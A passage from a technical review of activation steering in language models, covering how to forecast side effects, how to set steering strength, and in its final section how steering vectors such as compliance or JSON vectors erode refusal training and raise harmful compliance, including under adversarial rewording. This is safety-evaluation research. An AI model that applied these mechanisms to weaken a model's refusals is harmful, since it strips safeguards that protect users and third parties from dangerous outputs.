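Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in cross-effects for behaviours left out when fitting the prediction. The best of several variants explained 23%, but the best variant differed between models. Symmetry is not the only problem, since most mutual effects have matching signs.

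### Forecasting from ordinary replies

Ong and colleagues instead treat the two behaviours in a pair differently. One is something the researcher adds to the model, and the other is something to detect afterwards. Their forecast needs no steered replies:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies from the model. Record hidden states at the injection layer and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score the replies.
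2. For each behaviour $j$, fit a probe $r_j$, a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the later hidden state.
3. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one.
4. Pass the vector through the matrix and read the result with the probe:

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

A small invented example shows how this can produce opposite signs. Let hidden states have two numbers, and let $W$ leave them unchanged. The vectors are $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and their cosine similarity is 0.6 in either order. The probes are $r_A = (0.4, -0.8)$ and $r_B = (0.3, 0.5)$. The forecast effect of $A$ on $B$ is then

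$$v_A \cdot r_B = 0.3$$

and the forecast effect of $B$ on $A$ is

$$v_B \cdot r_A = 0.24 - 0.64 = -0.4$$

Each vector still increases its own behaviour, by 0.4 and 0.58.

The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of a vector when those effects were withheld from them. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 is no better than chance. The adjusted cosine corrects for the uneven spread of ordinary hidden states, which can make vectors look alike.

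| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Adjusted cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Steering the model, then reading the probes | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

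The forecast beats both cosine measures but is far from the limit. Actually steering the model and then applying the probes was hardly better, so the error comes mostly from the probes, not the matrix. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes detect reliably. With all 67 included, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

The forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time on the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time. But plain cosine similarity was right 66–75% of the time on its own largest predictions, and the difference was within statistical noise. The forecast also identified only about a fifth of the effects that were actually among the largest.

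The forecast was even worse at predicting how large an effect would be. Some behaviours, such as initiative, change under almost any steering, and a simple average of each behaviour's past shifts identified the biggest changes better than the forecast did. But computing that average requires earlier steering experiments on the same model, which the forecast was meant to make unnecessary. For now, the forecast is most useful for deciding which behaviours to test first.

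The formula could be applied to a function vector as easily as to a behaviour vector, though nobody appears to have tried this. It might not work, because the matrix $W$ comes from ordinary hidden states, and Shih and colleagues found that function vectors can be far longer than the natural differences between such states.

### How an overall score can hide the damage

Even a direct test can mislead if it reports only an aggregate score. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not reveal this difference.

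For example, suppose a model gives 40 stereotyped answers, 40 that go against the stereotype and 20 irrelevant ones, and steering changes these counts to 40, 55 and 5. A score that counts answers against the stereotype rises from 40 to 55, which looks like a large reduction in bias, even though the model gives just as many stereotyped answers as before.

Raedler and colleagues use "intervention fidelity" to mean the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended. They hypothesize that fine-tuning compresses hidden states into fewer directions, so that a vector for one behaviour overlaps with vectors for others. If they are right, results from pretrained models such as GPT-J may be a poor guide to the fine-tuned models that most people use.

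### The missing test for function vectors

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fully tested function vectors or task vectors outside their own task, with unrelated prompts, conflicting requests, long outputs and a broad set of other behaviours. Nadaf uses 4,032 pairs of templates, all to measure performance on the vector's own task. SteerScope, the test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, applies 15 measures to 23 methods. The methods include many kinds of behaviour vector but no function vector or task vector.

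*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024), an earlier comparison, came somewhat closer by measuring how varied the generated text remained when a function vector was added, though varied text can still contain any of the other side effects. It also found that function vectors pushed models away from the desired behaviour when the task was to change a text's sentiment, but that is a failure on the intended task.

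### A scorecard for one vector

A researcher could run such a test with existing methods. Suppose the vector is for antonyms and its user wants them only after a bare word and an arrow. The researcher commits to this scope in writing and chooses the layer and strength using prompts that are not in the test. For the first four rows, the model always picks its most likely token so answers don't vary by chance. Each of those rows has 200 prompts, and all the results are invented.

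| Test | Example | What to count | No vector | Antonym vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | "big →" | Right antonyms | 5% | 70% | 3% |
| Near | "The French word for big is" | Changed answers | 0% | 35% | 8% |
| Far | "17 + 5 =" | Changed answers | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| Conflicting | "A synonym of big is" | Antonyms | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Continuation | "big →" and 50 more tokens | Replies that wrongly reverse a later word | 4% | 22% | 5% |
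| Other behaviours | "How do I start running?" | Median shift on a four-point scale | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The random vector has the same length as the antonym vector and goes into the same place. On far prompts the two do about equal damage. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a share $q$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{200}}$$

or about two points when $q$ is 9%, so the one-point gap means nothing. The antonym vector probably disturbs arithmetic because of its size, and a lower strength might help. On near prompts the gap is 27 points, which points to the vector's direction. A scope detector that keeps the vector away from translation prompts would be a better remedy there.

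One random vector could be unusually harmless, so the researcher should average over several. A stricter control is a vector made by the same method from meaningless data. Yang and colleagues make one for behaviour vectors by splitting the training examples into two random groups and subtracting one group's average from the other's. The equivalent for a function vector would be the average of the same heads' outputs over prompts with shuffled answers. If that vector also changed many near answers, the cause would be something other than the antonym rule, such as the prompt format.

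The rows for near and far prompts should stay separate. If the researcher pooled the 200 near prompts with 800 far ones, the share of changed answers would be only 14%, and the vector would seem to have a locality of 86%. Adding more arithmetic questions would raise that figure without making the vector any safer for people who want translations.

Two of the rows need more detail before anyone acts on them. For conflicting prompts, counting synonyms as well would show which answers the vector replaced. If their share fell from 60% to 45%, the vector mostly replaced answers that were already wrong. A fall to 10% would mean it overrode most of the requests the model used to meet. For near prompts, the word-by-word count suggested earlier for Nadaf's data would show how much harm the 70 changes did. If 55 went from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right and 10 from one wrong answer to another,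 a model that began with 130 right translations would end with 80.

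## Setting the strength: how much ability is lost for the control gained

Lowering the strength is the simplest way to reduce side effects, but it also weakens the intended effect. Choosing a strength therefore means deciding how much ability to give up for control. Researchers have studied this trade-off mainly for behaviour vectors. The evidence on task representations is scattered, but it suggests lowering the strength may not always help.

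### Preference and utility

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of steering into two parts. *Preference* is how strongly the model leans towards a trait, and *utility* is how well it still does the task. Suppose a user asks for a short restaurant review and the vector is meant to make the model positive. A readable but scathing review has high utility and low preference. A jumble of pleasant words and a Python script about restaurants both have low utility.

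To measure both, they write two answers to each prompt, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. With $P_+$ and $P_-$ for the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers,

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

For example, suppose the positive and negative answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 before steering and 0.18 and 0.02 after it. Preference doubles from 1.1 to 2.2, but utility falls from −0.4 to −1.4, and even the positive answer becomes less likely. A test that only compares the two answers, like the one Tan and colleagues used, would show the rise in preference but not the fall in utility.

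The utility measure counts any answer other than the two expected ones as a failure, even a good review worded differently, so it is better for tracking changes than for judging how useful the output is.

### Why control rises and then stalls

In Xu and colleagues' explanation of the trade-off, ordinary text produces hidden states in only a small region of the space of possible states, and training prepares the later layers for that region. Weak steering keeps the state in or near the region, but strong steering moves it outside, where the later layers handle it less reliably.

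They describe this with a validity factor $D(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1, which falls as strength $\alpha$ takes the state away from the region:

$$\text{preference}(\alpha) = (a\alpha + b)\,D(\alpha) + c, \qquad \text{utility}(\alpha) = d\,D(\alpha) + e$$

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $a$ measures how well the vector lines up with the trait, and $b$ is how much the prompt alone favors the trait. $\alpha_0$ is the point on the line nearest the stable region, and $L$ and $p$ set how fast validity falls away from that point. $\alpha_0$, $L$ and $p$ can differ between positive and negative strengths, while $c$, $d$ and $e$ are constants. At low strengths $D$ is close to 1, so preference rises linearly, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) had derived. At higher strengths, the fall in $D$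 cancels the growth of $a\alpha$. Utility has no $a\alpha$ term because Xu and colleagues assume that the vector doesn't directly raise or lower utility.

Tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with traits such as power-seeking, gave curves of roughly this shape. Preference rose in a straight line, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides, although a slight push sometimes raised it. The formulas explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and could fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The distance from the stable region was also inferred from the fits, not measured.

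Strong steering can also spoil text without any such region. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model that converts a hidden state directly into word probabilities. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of word $z$ on prompts that show the trait, minus its average on prompts that don't. Under their assumptions, steering changes the probability $p(z)$ to

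$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_w p(w)\,e^{\alpha M(w)}}$$

A word gains probability only while its $M$ is above the average for the words the model currently favours. Stronger steering raises that average, so the probability of most words rises and then falls. In this invented example, three words that could follow "The food was" have $M$ values of 0, 2 and 3.

| Strength | "cold" | "good" | "superb" |
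|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

At strength 2, the model's output is mostly positive and its word choice still varies. At strength 4, it almost always produces "superb", and if this happens at every position, the text will be repetitive. Words outside the trait reach their highest probability at lower strengths than words within it, which leaves a useful range between the two peaks. But the peaks vary from prompt to prompt, so no single strength is best for all prompts.

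Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models. They acknowledge that they treat each trait as a separate set of words in their theory, which isn't true of real traits. Both mechanisms could operate in a real model, and they need different remedies. Keeping the state inside the stable region would address the first mechanism, but the vector could still concentrate probability on a few words.

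### Do weight updates follow the same curves?

Xu and colleagues ran the same tests after updating the model's weights, either by retraining one matrix in a layer or by using LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to a matrix. Like a steering vector, both updates add a term to the hidden state. If $h$ is the layer's input, a weight update adds $\alpha(\Delta W h + \Delta b)$, while a vector adds $\alpha v$. The curves had much the same shape for all three methods, so changing weights does not avoid the trade-off.

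The methods differed more in how well a curve fitted on training prompts predicted results on new ones. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that. The ranges cover different training methods.

| Method | Preference, Gemma | Preference, Qwen | Utility, Gemma | Utility, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
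| Retrained matrix | −0.81 to 0.27 | −3.79 to −0.63 | 0.86 to 0.89 | −1.14 to 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Vector | 0.53 to 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.98 |

A likely reason is that $\Delta W h$ depends on the input, so the same strength produces a different change on each prompt, while an injected vector always produces the same change. This gives injection a practical advantage, because a strength chosen on one set of prompts is more likely to work on another. However, most of the bad scores come from one benchmark with only eight test examples per concept.

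These weight updates also changed general traits rather than single facts. The methods tested did not include ROME or MEMIT, so the result doesn't show that factual edits follow the same curves.

The trade-off depends on the vector's quality as well as its strength. Xu and colleagues trained vectors with an objective called SPLIT, which widens the gap between the two answers while keeping both likely. These vectors scored about 1.65 out of 2 in both Gemma and Qwen on a combined measure of trait, instruction-following and fluency. Vectors made by subtracting averages scored 1.06 in Gemma and 1.00 in Qwen.

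### Some behaviours tolerate more than others

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B at steering strengths from 1 to 20. A judge model scored each reply for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait typically peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily. A few behaviours, mostly formatting, kept improving with stronger steering.

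In this test, formatting habits and stock characters such as pirates peaked highest. Personality traits and behaviours such as deception peaked lower and faded sooner, and imitations of public figures did worst. But when Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, steered personality traits averaged 90.8 out of 100 and stock characters 67.1. The order of the categories is therefore uncertain, though they differ widely in both tests.

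Steered replies averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. Those averages cover all trials, probably including strengths that nobody would choose, so well-tuned steering should lower the scores less.

Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (−0.05) between steering success and the size of the difference between positive and negative examples, so that size is a poor guide to choosing the strength. For a vegan persona, vectors made from larger datasets worked at higher strengths before quality collapsed, presumably because averaging removed more of the noise.

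### Function vectors and fluency

An early comparison, *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024), tested function vectors against *in-context vectors* in Llama 2 7B models. An in-context vector comes from contrasting pairs of texts, much like a behaviour vector, and the researchers add it at every layer and token. They measured fluency mainly by the variety of short word sequences, which falls when text becomes repetitive.

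| Task | Measure | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | Accuracy | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| | Variety | 3.23 | 3.26 | 3.21 |
| Remove toxicity | Success | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| | Variety | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Make sentiment positive | Success | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| | Variety | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

Function vectors were better at the precise task and did not reduce variety on that task. In-context vectors were better at changing style but made the text considerably less fluent. Their success rates are also inflated, because the researchers excluded replies with very low variety from the scoring. A different format for the examples made the text more fluent but weakened the steering somewhat.

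The study tuned the strength of in-context vectors but not of function vectors. When the researchers tried to vary the strength of a function vector, the model wrote incoherent text. Fluency also began to collapse when they added the vector at more than two layers.

Later work seems to contradict this. Wessel got the best results at a strength of 25, and Shih and colleagues used 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. But these experiments scored only the model's immediate answer. A strongly steered model can give the right next word and then write nonsense, which such a test would not detect, so a strength chosen on one-word answers needs a separate check on longer text. Differences between models could also explain the conflict.

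### A sharp switch between functions

Unlike a trait, which can increase by degrees, a program that adds up digits cannot gradually become one that multiplies them. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (October 2026) examined what happens between two such programs in Gemma 4 31B. They edited the key-value cache at the last few tokens of the prompt rather than using function vectors. The cache is where a model stores what its attention heads need from earlier tokens.

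If $Z(f)$ is the stored state when the prompt asks for function $f$, and $Z(f^*)$ the state for another function, the edited state is

$$Z_\alpha = Z(f) + \alpha\,[Z(f^*) - Z(f)]$$

The model should write the first function at $\alpha = 0$ and the second at $\alpha = 1$. In between, it switched abruptly from one to the other. Fewer of its programs were valid near the switch. Validity rose once the state was past the switch, then fell again when the edit went well beyond the target.

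Programs stayed valid much further when the researchers moved the state towards the second function than when they moved it in the opposite direction or a random one. In another test, they subtracted the state for a plain digit sum from the state for a squared digit sum. Adding this difference to the states for the product and the maximum produced the squared versions of those functions, but only at intermediate strengths.

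This pattern fits the idea of a stable region, but the line apparently runs from one stable region to another through a gap, since the model reaches both end states by itself. The validity curve that Xu and colleagues fit has only one peak on each side of zero, so it cannot describe such a gap.

Because of this gap, halving a working strength as a precaution could leave the model between two functions, where its output is worse than at either end. An average over many prompts might hide this, because the switch could come at a different strength for each prompt and the average would still rise smoothly. It is unknown whether function vectors behave this way, and their working strengths can push states much further than the natural differences that Christensen and colleagues used.

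### A procedure that limits the loss

These curves all show a trade-off, but they don't provide a rule for where to stop. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) gives a procedure for choosing the strength of behaviour vectors. It covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and steers each behaviour both up and down.

1. Make a vector for every behaviour at every layer, and scale the vectors at each layer to a common length.
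2. Fix the layer. On separate questions with two possible answers, scan all layers at strengths −1 and 1. Then test nine layers around the best one at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.
3. At that layer, run three ability tests at every strength: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). For each test, compute the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy.
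4. Allow a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the strengths that stay within the limit on all three tests, choose the one with the largest gain in the behaviour.
5. Freeze the layer and strength.
6. Retest on new questions. The setting survives if the gain is still clearly above zero and all three abilities are still within the limit. If it fails, the researcher does not pick another strength.

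With $G(\alpha)$ for the gain, $\Delta A_k(\alpha)$ for the change in accuracy on test $k$, LCB for the lower end of the interval and $\varepsilon$ for the allowed loss, step 4 chooses

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_\alpha\ G(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k\ \text{LCB}[\Delta A_k(\alpha)] \ge -\varepsilon$$

A strength of zero always meets the limit, so the best setting can be no steering. Raj calls the resulting set of best settings the *behaviour-capability frontier*. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

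| Allowed loss | Nonzero strength chosen | Survived the retest | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioural effect barely changed on new questions. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 12.5 percentage points when Raj chose the strength and 12.4 on the new questions. Under the tightest limit on lost ability, 23 of the 24 settings kept a clear effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

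Many of those failures may be due to chance, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 8% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The model has lost nothing on average, but the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{1500}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

and the lower end of the interval is more than a point below zero. The setting therefore fails the one-point limit without any real loss. Limits this tight need much larger tests.

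### What the controls and extra tests found

Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each. The first kind was a random vector of the same length as the real one. The second came from the same examples as the real vector, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random. For the third, Raj adjusted random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence.

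None of the three kinds of control vector had much effect on the behaviour on average. The real vector beat nearly all of the random vectors in 96% of settings, nearly all of the vectors matched for disturbance in 84%, and nearly all of the shuffled-label vectors in 72%. The shuffled-label figure was only 53% in Llama 3.1. A shuffled-label vector can keep some of the true direction by chance, and scaling it up to full length would amplify that part.

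The settings did more damage to abilities that the procedure had not protected. With a three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, and it rose more where the push was larger relative to the hidden state. The mathematics figure is imprecise because it comes from 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Still, mathematics requires a chain of correct steps, so small disturbances at each token can add up in a way that wouldn't show on a multiple-choice test.

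Steering that worked on two-choice questions did not always work in free writing either. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy scored 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 when steered in either direction. A judge model gave these scores, and Raj did not check them against human ratings. In Llama 3.1, some steered replies also ran to the 4,096-token limit without ending, which is a failure regardless of the judge's scores.

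### Choosing a strength from a table

The following invented results show how to choose the strength for one behaviour vector. The last three columns give the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Strength | Gain in behaviour | Knowledge | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 9 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −1.1 |
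| 1.5 | 15 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 14 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −6.2 |

With a one-point limit, the researcher has to use strength 0.5. A three-point limit allows strength 1 but not 1.5, where common sense may have fallen by 3.6 points. The average of the three figures at 1.5 is −2.9, so a rule based on the average would have allowed it. With a five-point limit, the best choice is 1.5, because strength 2 exceeds the limit and is also less effective.

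Suppose that on new questions the worst figure is −2.2 at strength 1 and −1.2 at strength 0.5. Strength 1 is still within the three-point limit, so the researcher can keep it if its effect on behaviour also holds up, but strength 0.5 now exceeds the one-point limit. The researcher should report that failure and not try 0.4 on the same questions, because with enough attempts some strength would eventually pass by luck.

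### Adapting the procedure to a function vector

Nobody appears to have run this procedure on a function vector, and several steps would have to change. The measure of gain would be accuracy on prompts within the chosen scope, such as bare words followed by an arrow. The layer search would cover only positive strengths, because subtracting an antonym vector has no obvious purpose.

Some function vectors work best at a strength of 10 or 25, so Raj's range of −2 to 2 would be too narrow. Nadaf searched from 0.5 to 5 and then more finely around the best value. A finer search like this would also help locate any sharp switch, but it would have to cover a wider range.

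The strength number alone says little about the size of the push. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), adding each selected head's vector at its own layer, with a strength of 10, scored 0.570 on average, compared with 0.442 for adding their sum at one place. Li and colleagues suspect that function vectors need scaling up in the later layers of Gemma 3, where the residual stream is larger. Raj's relative strength makes such settings easier to compare. For a vector $v$ and hidden states $h$, it is

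$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert h \rVert}$$

or the length of the push divided by the typical length of the state it changes.

The list of protected abilities needs the most thought. Multiple-choice tests would catch some damage, but the limit should also cover the prompts in the earlier scorecard: translation, arithmetic, requests for synonyms and long replies. If the user plans to run a scope detector, it should be on during these tests so that they measure the system as people will use it.

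Each test would need more than the scorecard's 200 prompts. With only 200, a vector that changed 8% of the answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, would fail even a three-point limit.

The same controls would apply here, with vectors from shuffled examples in place of shuffled labels. They matter because the injected direction may be less specific to its task than it seems. Shih and colleagues found that Llama responded selectively to the function vector for its task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size.

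After fixing the layer and strength, the researcher would retest on new words, new templates and new out-of-scope prompts. The selected strength might well be zero, since function vectors can require very large strengths to work. That would mean no tested strength produces antonyms with an acceptable loss of ability, at least without a scope detector.

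## Testing whether refusal and other safety behaviour survive

Steering can make a chat model answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse, even when the steering is meant for something unrelated to safety. Ability tests like Raj's don't measure this. The usual measure is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. All the measurements below come from behaviour vectors and closely related methods, not from task representations.

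### How a harmless vector can weaken refusal

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, propose two connected explanations. One concerns the first few words of the reply. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ splits into an opening of $k$ tokens and the rest:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k})$$

On a harmful request, a safety-trained model puts most of the probability on openings such as "I can't help", and the rest of the reply follows from the opening. A vector that favours direct answers, or replies that start with a bracket, makes those openings less likely. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 97% of the time, and 90% of its other openings lead to a harmful answer. Harmful compliance is then about 3%. If steering lowers the refusal rate to 60%, harmful compliance rises to 36%, even though the model continues from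 each kind of opening as it did before.

Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models along 125 harmful replies written by another model. The KL divergence was largest at the first few tokens and then quickly settled. This shows where steering changes the predictions, but doesn't prove that the lost probability came from refusals. In their sample replies, though, steering does turn refusal into compliance from the first word.

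The other explanation concerns the model's representation of the request. A simple classifier can tell harmful from harmless requests by their hidden states, so a model might decide whether to refuse by comparing a score $w \cdot h$ with a threshold, where $w$ is a direction that marks harmfulness. Steering changes the score to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

If $w \cdot v$ is negative, every request looks less harmful by the same amount, and those nearest the threshold cross it first. At layer 30, about 60% of harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a boundary after steering. However, the researchers drew that boundary on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which distorts distances, so the percentage is only a rough guide to what happens in the model.

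### Vectors for compliance and JSON

Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors that a developer might use. To stop models from refusing harmless requests, they made a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short helpful reply. They also made a JSON vector from 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The compliance vector reduced Gemma 7B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

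The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests in their original wording. The compliance vector raised harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2 7B. The second increase is smaller but more worrying, because the JSON vector comes from examples unrelated to refusal. The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so some loss of refusal was to be expected.

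Steering also made the model more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. When an automated method reworded the harmful requests, Llama 2 7B answered 77% of them without steering, 89% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector. With two other methods, the JSON vector raised the rate by 4 and 6 percentage points, but on only 50 requests, so these are differences of two and three answers.

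### An audit of six models

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made each vector from multiple-choice questions and applied it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A judge model classified replies to harmful requests as safe, harmful or incomprehensible.

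In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards self-awareness raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42% on plainly worded requests. This is an extreme case. Averaged over all vectors and strengths, the model's harmful compliance changed by only 3.3 points on such requests, but by 20.6 points with one simple adversarial template. A test that uses only plain requests can therefore miss most of the damage.

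A vector's name was a poor guide to whether steering with it would make a model refuse more or less. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models more compliant, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them refuse more. More refusal is not necessarily an improvement, either. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered compliance with harmful requests but sharply increased refusals of harmless ones.

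Within the Qwen family, the average change under the same template rose from 1.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 20.6 at 14 billion, but was only 12.7 at 32 billion. These results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. The models in both studies are also fairly old. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) got harmful replies on many subjects from the newer Qwen3.5 27B by using vectors derived from fine-tuning on insecure code, though such vectors have almost no harmless purpose.

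### SteeringSafety and behaviour other than refusal

Safety training shapes other behaviours besides refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three kinds of behaviour and measured the effects on seven, using 17 datasets.

| Behaviour | What the tests cover | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Answers to harmful requests | Yes, to increase it |
| Hallucination | Contradicting a supplied text, inventing facts | Yes, to reduce it |
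| Bias | Stereotyped answers, agreement with toxic statements | Yes, to reduce it |
| Social behaviour | Sycophancy, favouring brands, claiming human traits, prolonging chats | No |
| Reasoning | Expert-level and simple questions | No |
| Honesty | Common misconceptions, slipping changes into a reworded opinion | No |
| Moral and political judgement | Ethical dilemmas, left- and right-leaning statements | No |

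They compared five methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three of the methods (CAA, PCA and LAT) add a direction to the hidden state. The other two (DIM and ACE) remove one, so their results are less relevant to injection. For side effects, the study reports the root mean square of the changes in the $n$ scores outside the steered category:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

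The entanglement score counts improvements and losses alike, and it can make a serious failure look moderate. If refusal falls by 40 points and 15 other scores stay the same, entanglement is only 10 points.

Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed the most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have seen almost nothing wrong. Steering against hallucination also had opposite effects in different models, moving Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

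In the most relevant case for refusal, steering meant to stop Llama 3.1 8B from contradicting the text in its prompt partly removed the model's refusals and made it more biased and worse at ethical dilemmas. These side effects occurred even with conditional steering, which applies the intervention only when a scope detector allows it. Conditional steering reduced side effects overall compared with unrestricted steering, but it worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the detector's threshold.

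When Siu and colleagues deliberately steered models to answer harmful requests, Llama became much more biased and did worse on moral questions, while Qwen hardly changed on either. Testing refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether the other behaviours have changed.

### Does similarity to refusal predict the harm?

If a vector weakens refusal by pushing against a direction that the model uses for refusing, a developer could screen vectors without generating text by measuring their cosine similarity to a *refusal direction*, typically the average hidden state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Li and colleagues find that this method works in five of their six models, but the cross-effect study by Ong and colleagues finds that it doesn't work.

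| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Harmful requests in one adversarial template | 96 varied prompts, 16 of them borderline |
| Outcome | Change in harmful compliance | Change in a judge's refusal score |
| Models | Six | Three |
| Vectors per model | About nine | 46 to 51 |
| Correlation if the check works | Negative | Positive |
| Correlation found | −0.92 to −0.95 in five models, 0.15 in Qwen 3B | −0.22 to −0.11 |

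A vector that resembles refusal should lower compliance but raise a refusal score, so the expected signs differ. Ong and colleagues' negative correlations therefore don't confirm the audit. They are statistically compatible with zero, but their confidence intervals reach no higher than 0.19, which rules out the moderate positive correlation a useful screening test would need.

Both studies include Qwen2.5 7B, where the correlation was −0.92 in the audit and −0.11 in Ong and colleagues' study, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. The prompts probably matter more. Most of Ong and colleagues' prompts are requests the model would answer anyway, such as fixing a piece of code, so a vector that weakens refusal can hardly lower the score on them. Many of the 16 borderline prompts are also harmless questions that only sound dangerous, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that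 they did not test resistance to adversarial prompts. In the audit, every request was harmful, and the template had already brought the models closer to answering.

The audit also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues' main analysis uses the template that showed the clearest effect. They don't state how many vectors it includes, but the correlation and p-value they report for Qwen 3B imply about nine. With so few points, one or two vectors with extreme similarities can produce a very high correlation. Scoring Ong and colleagues' larger set of vectors on the audit's harmful requests would do much to settle the question.

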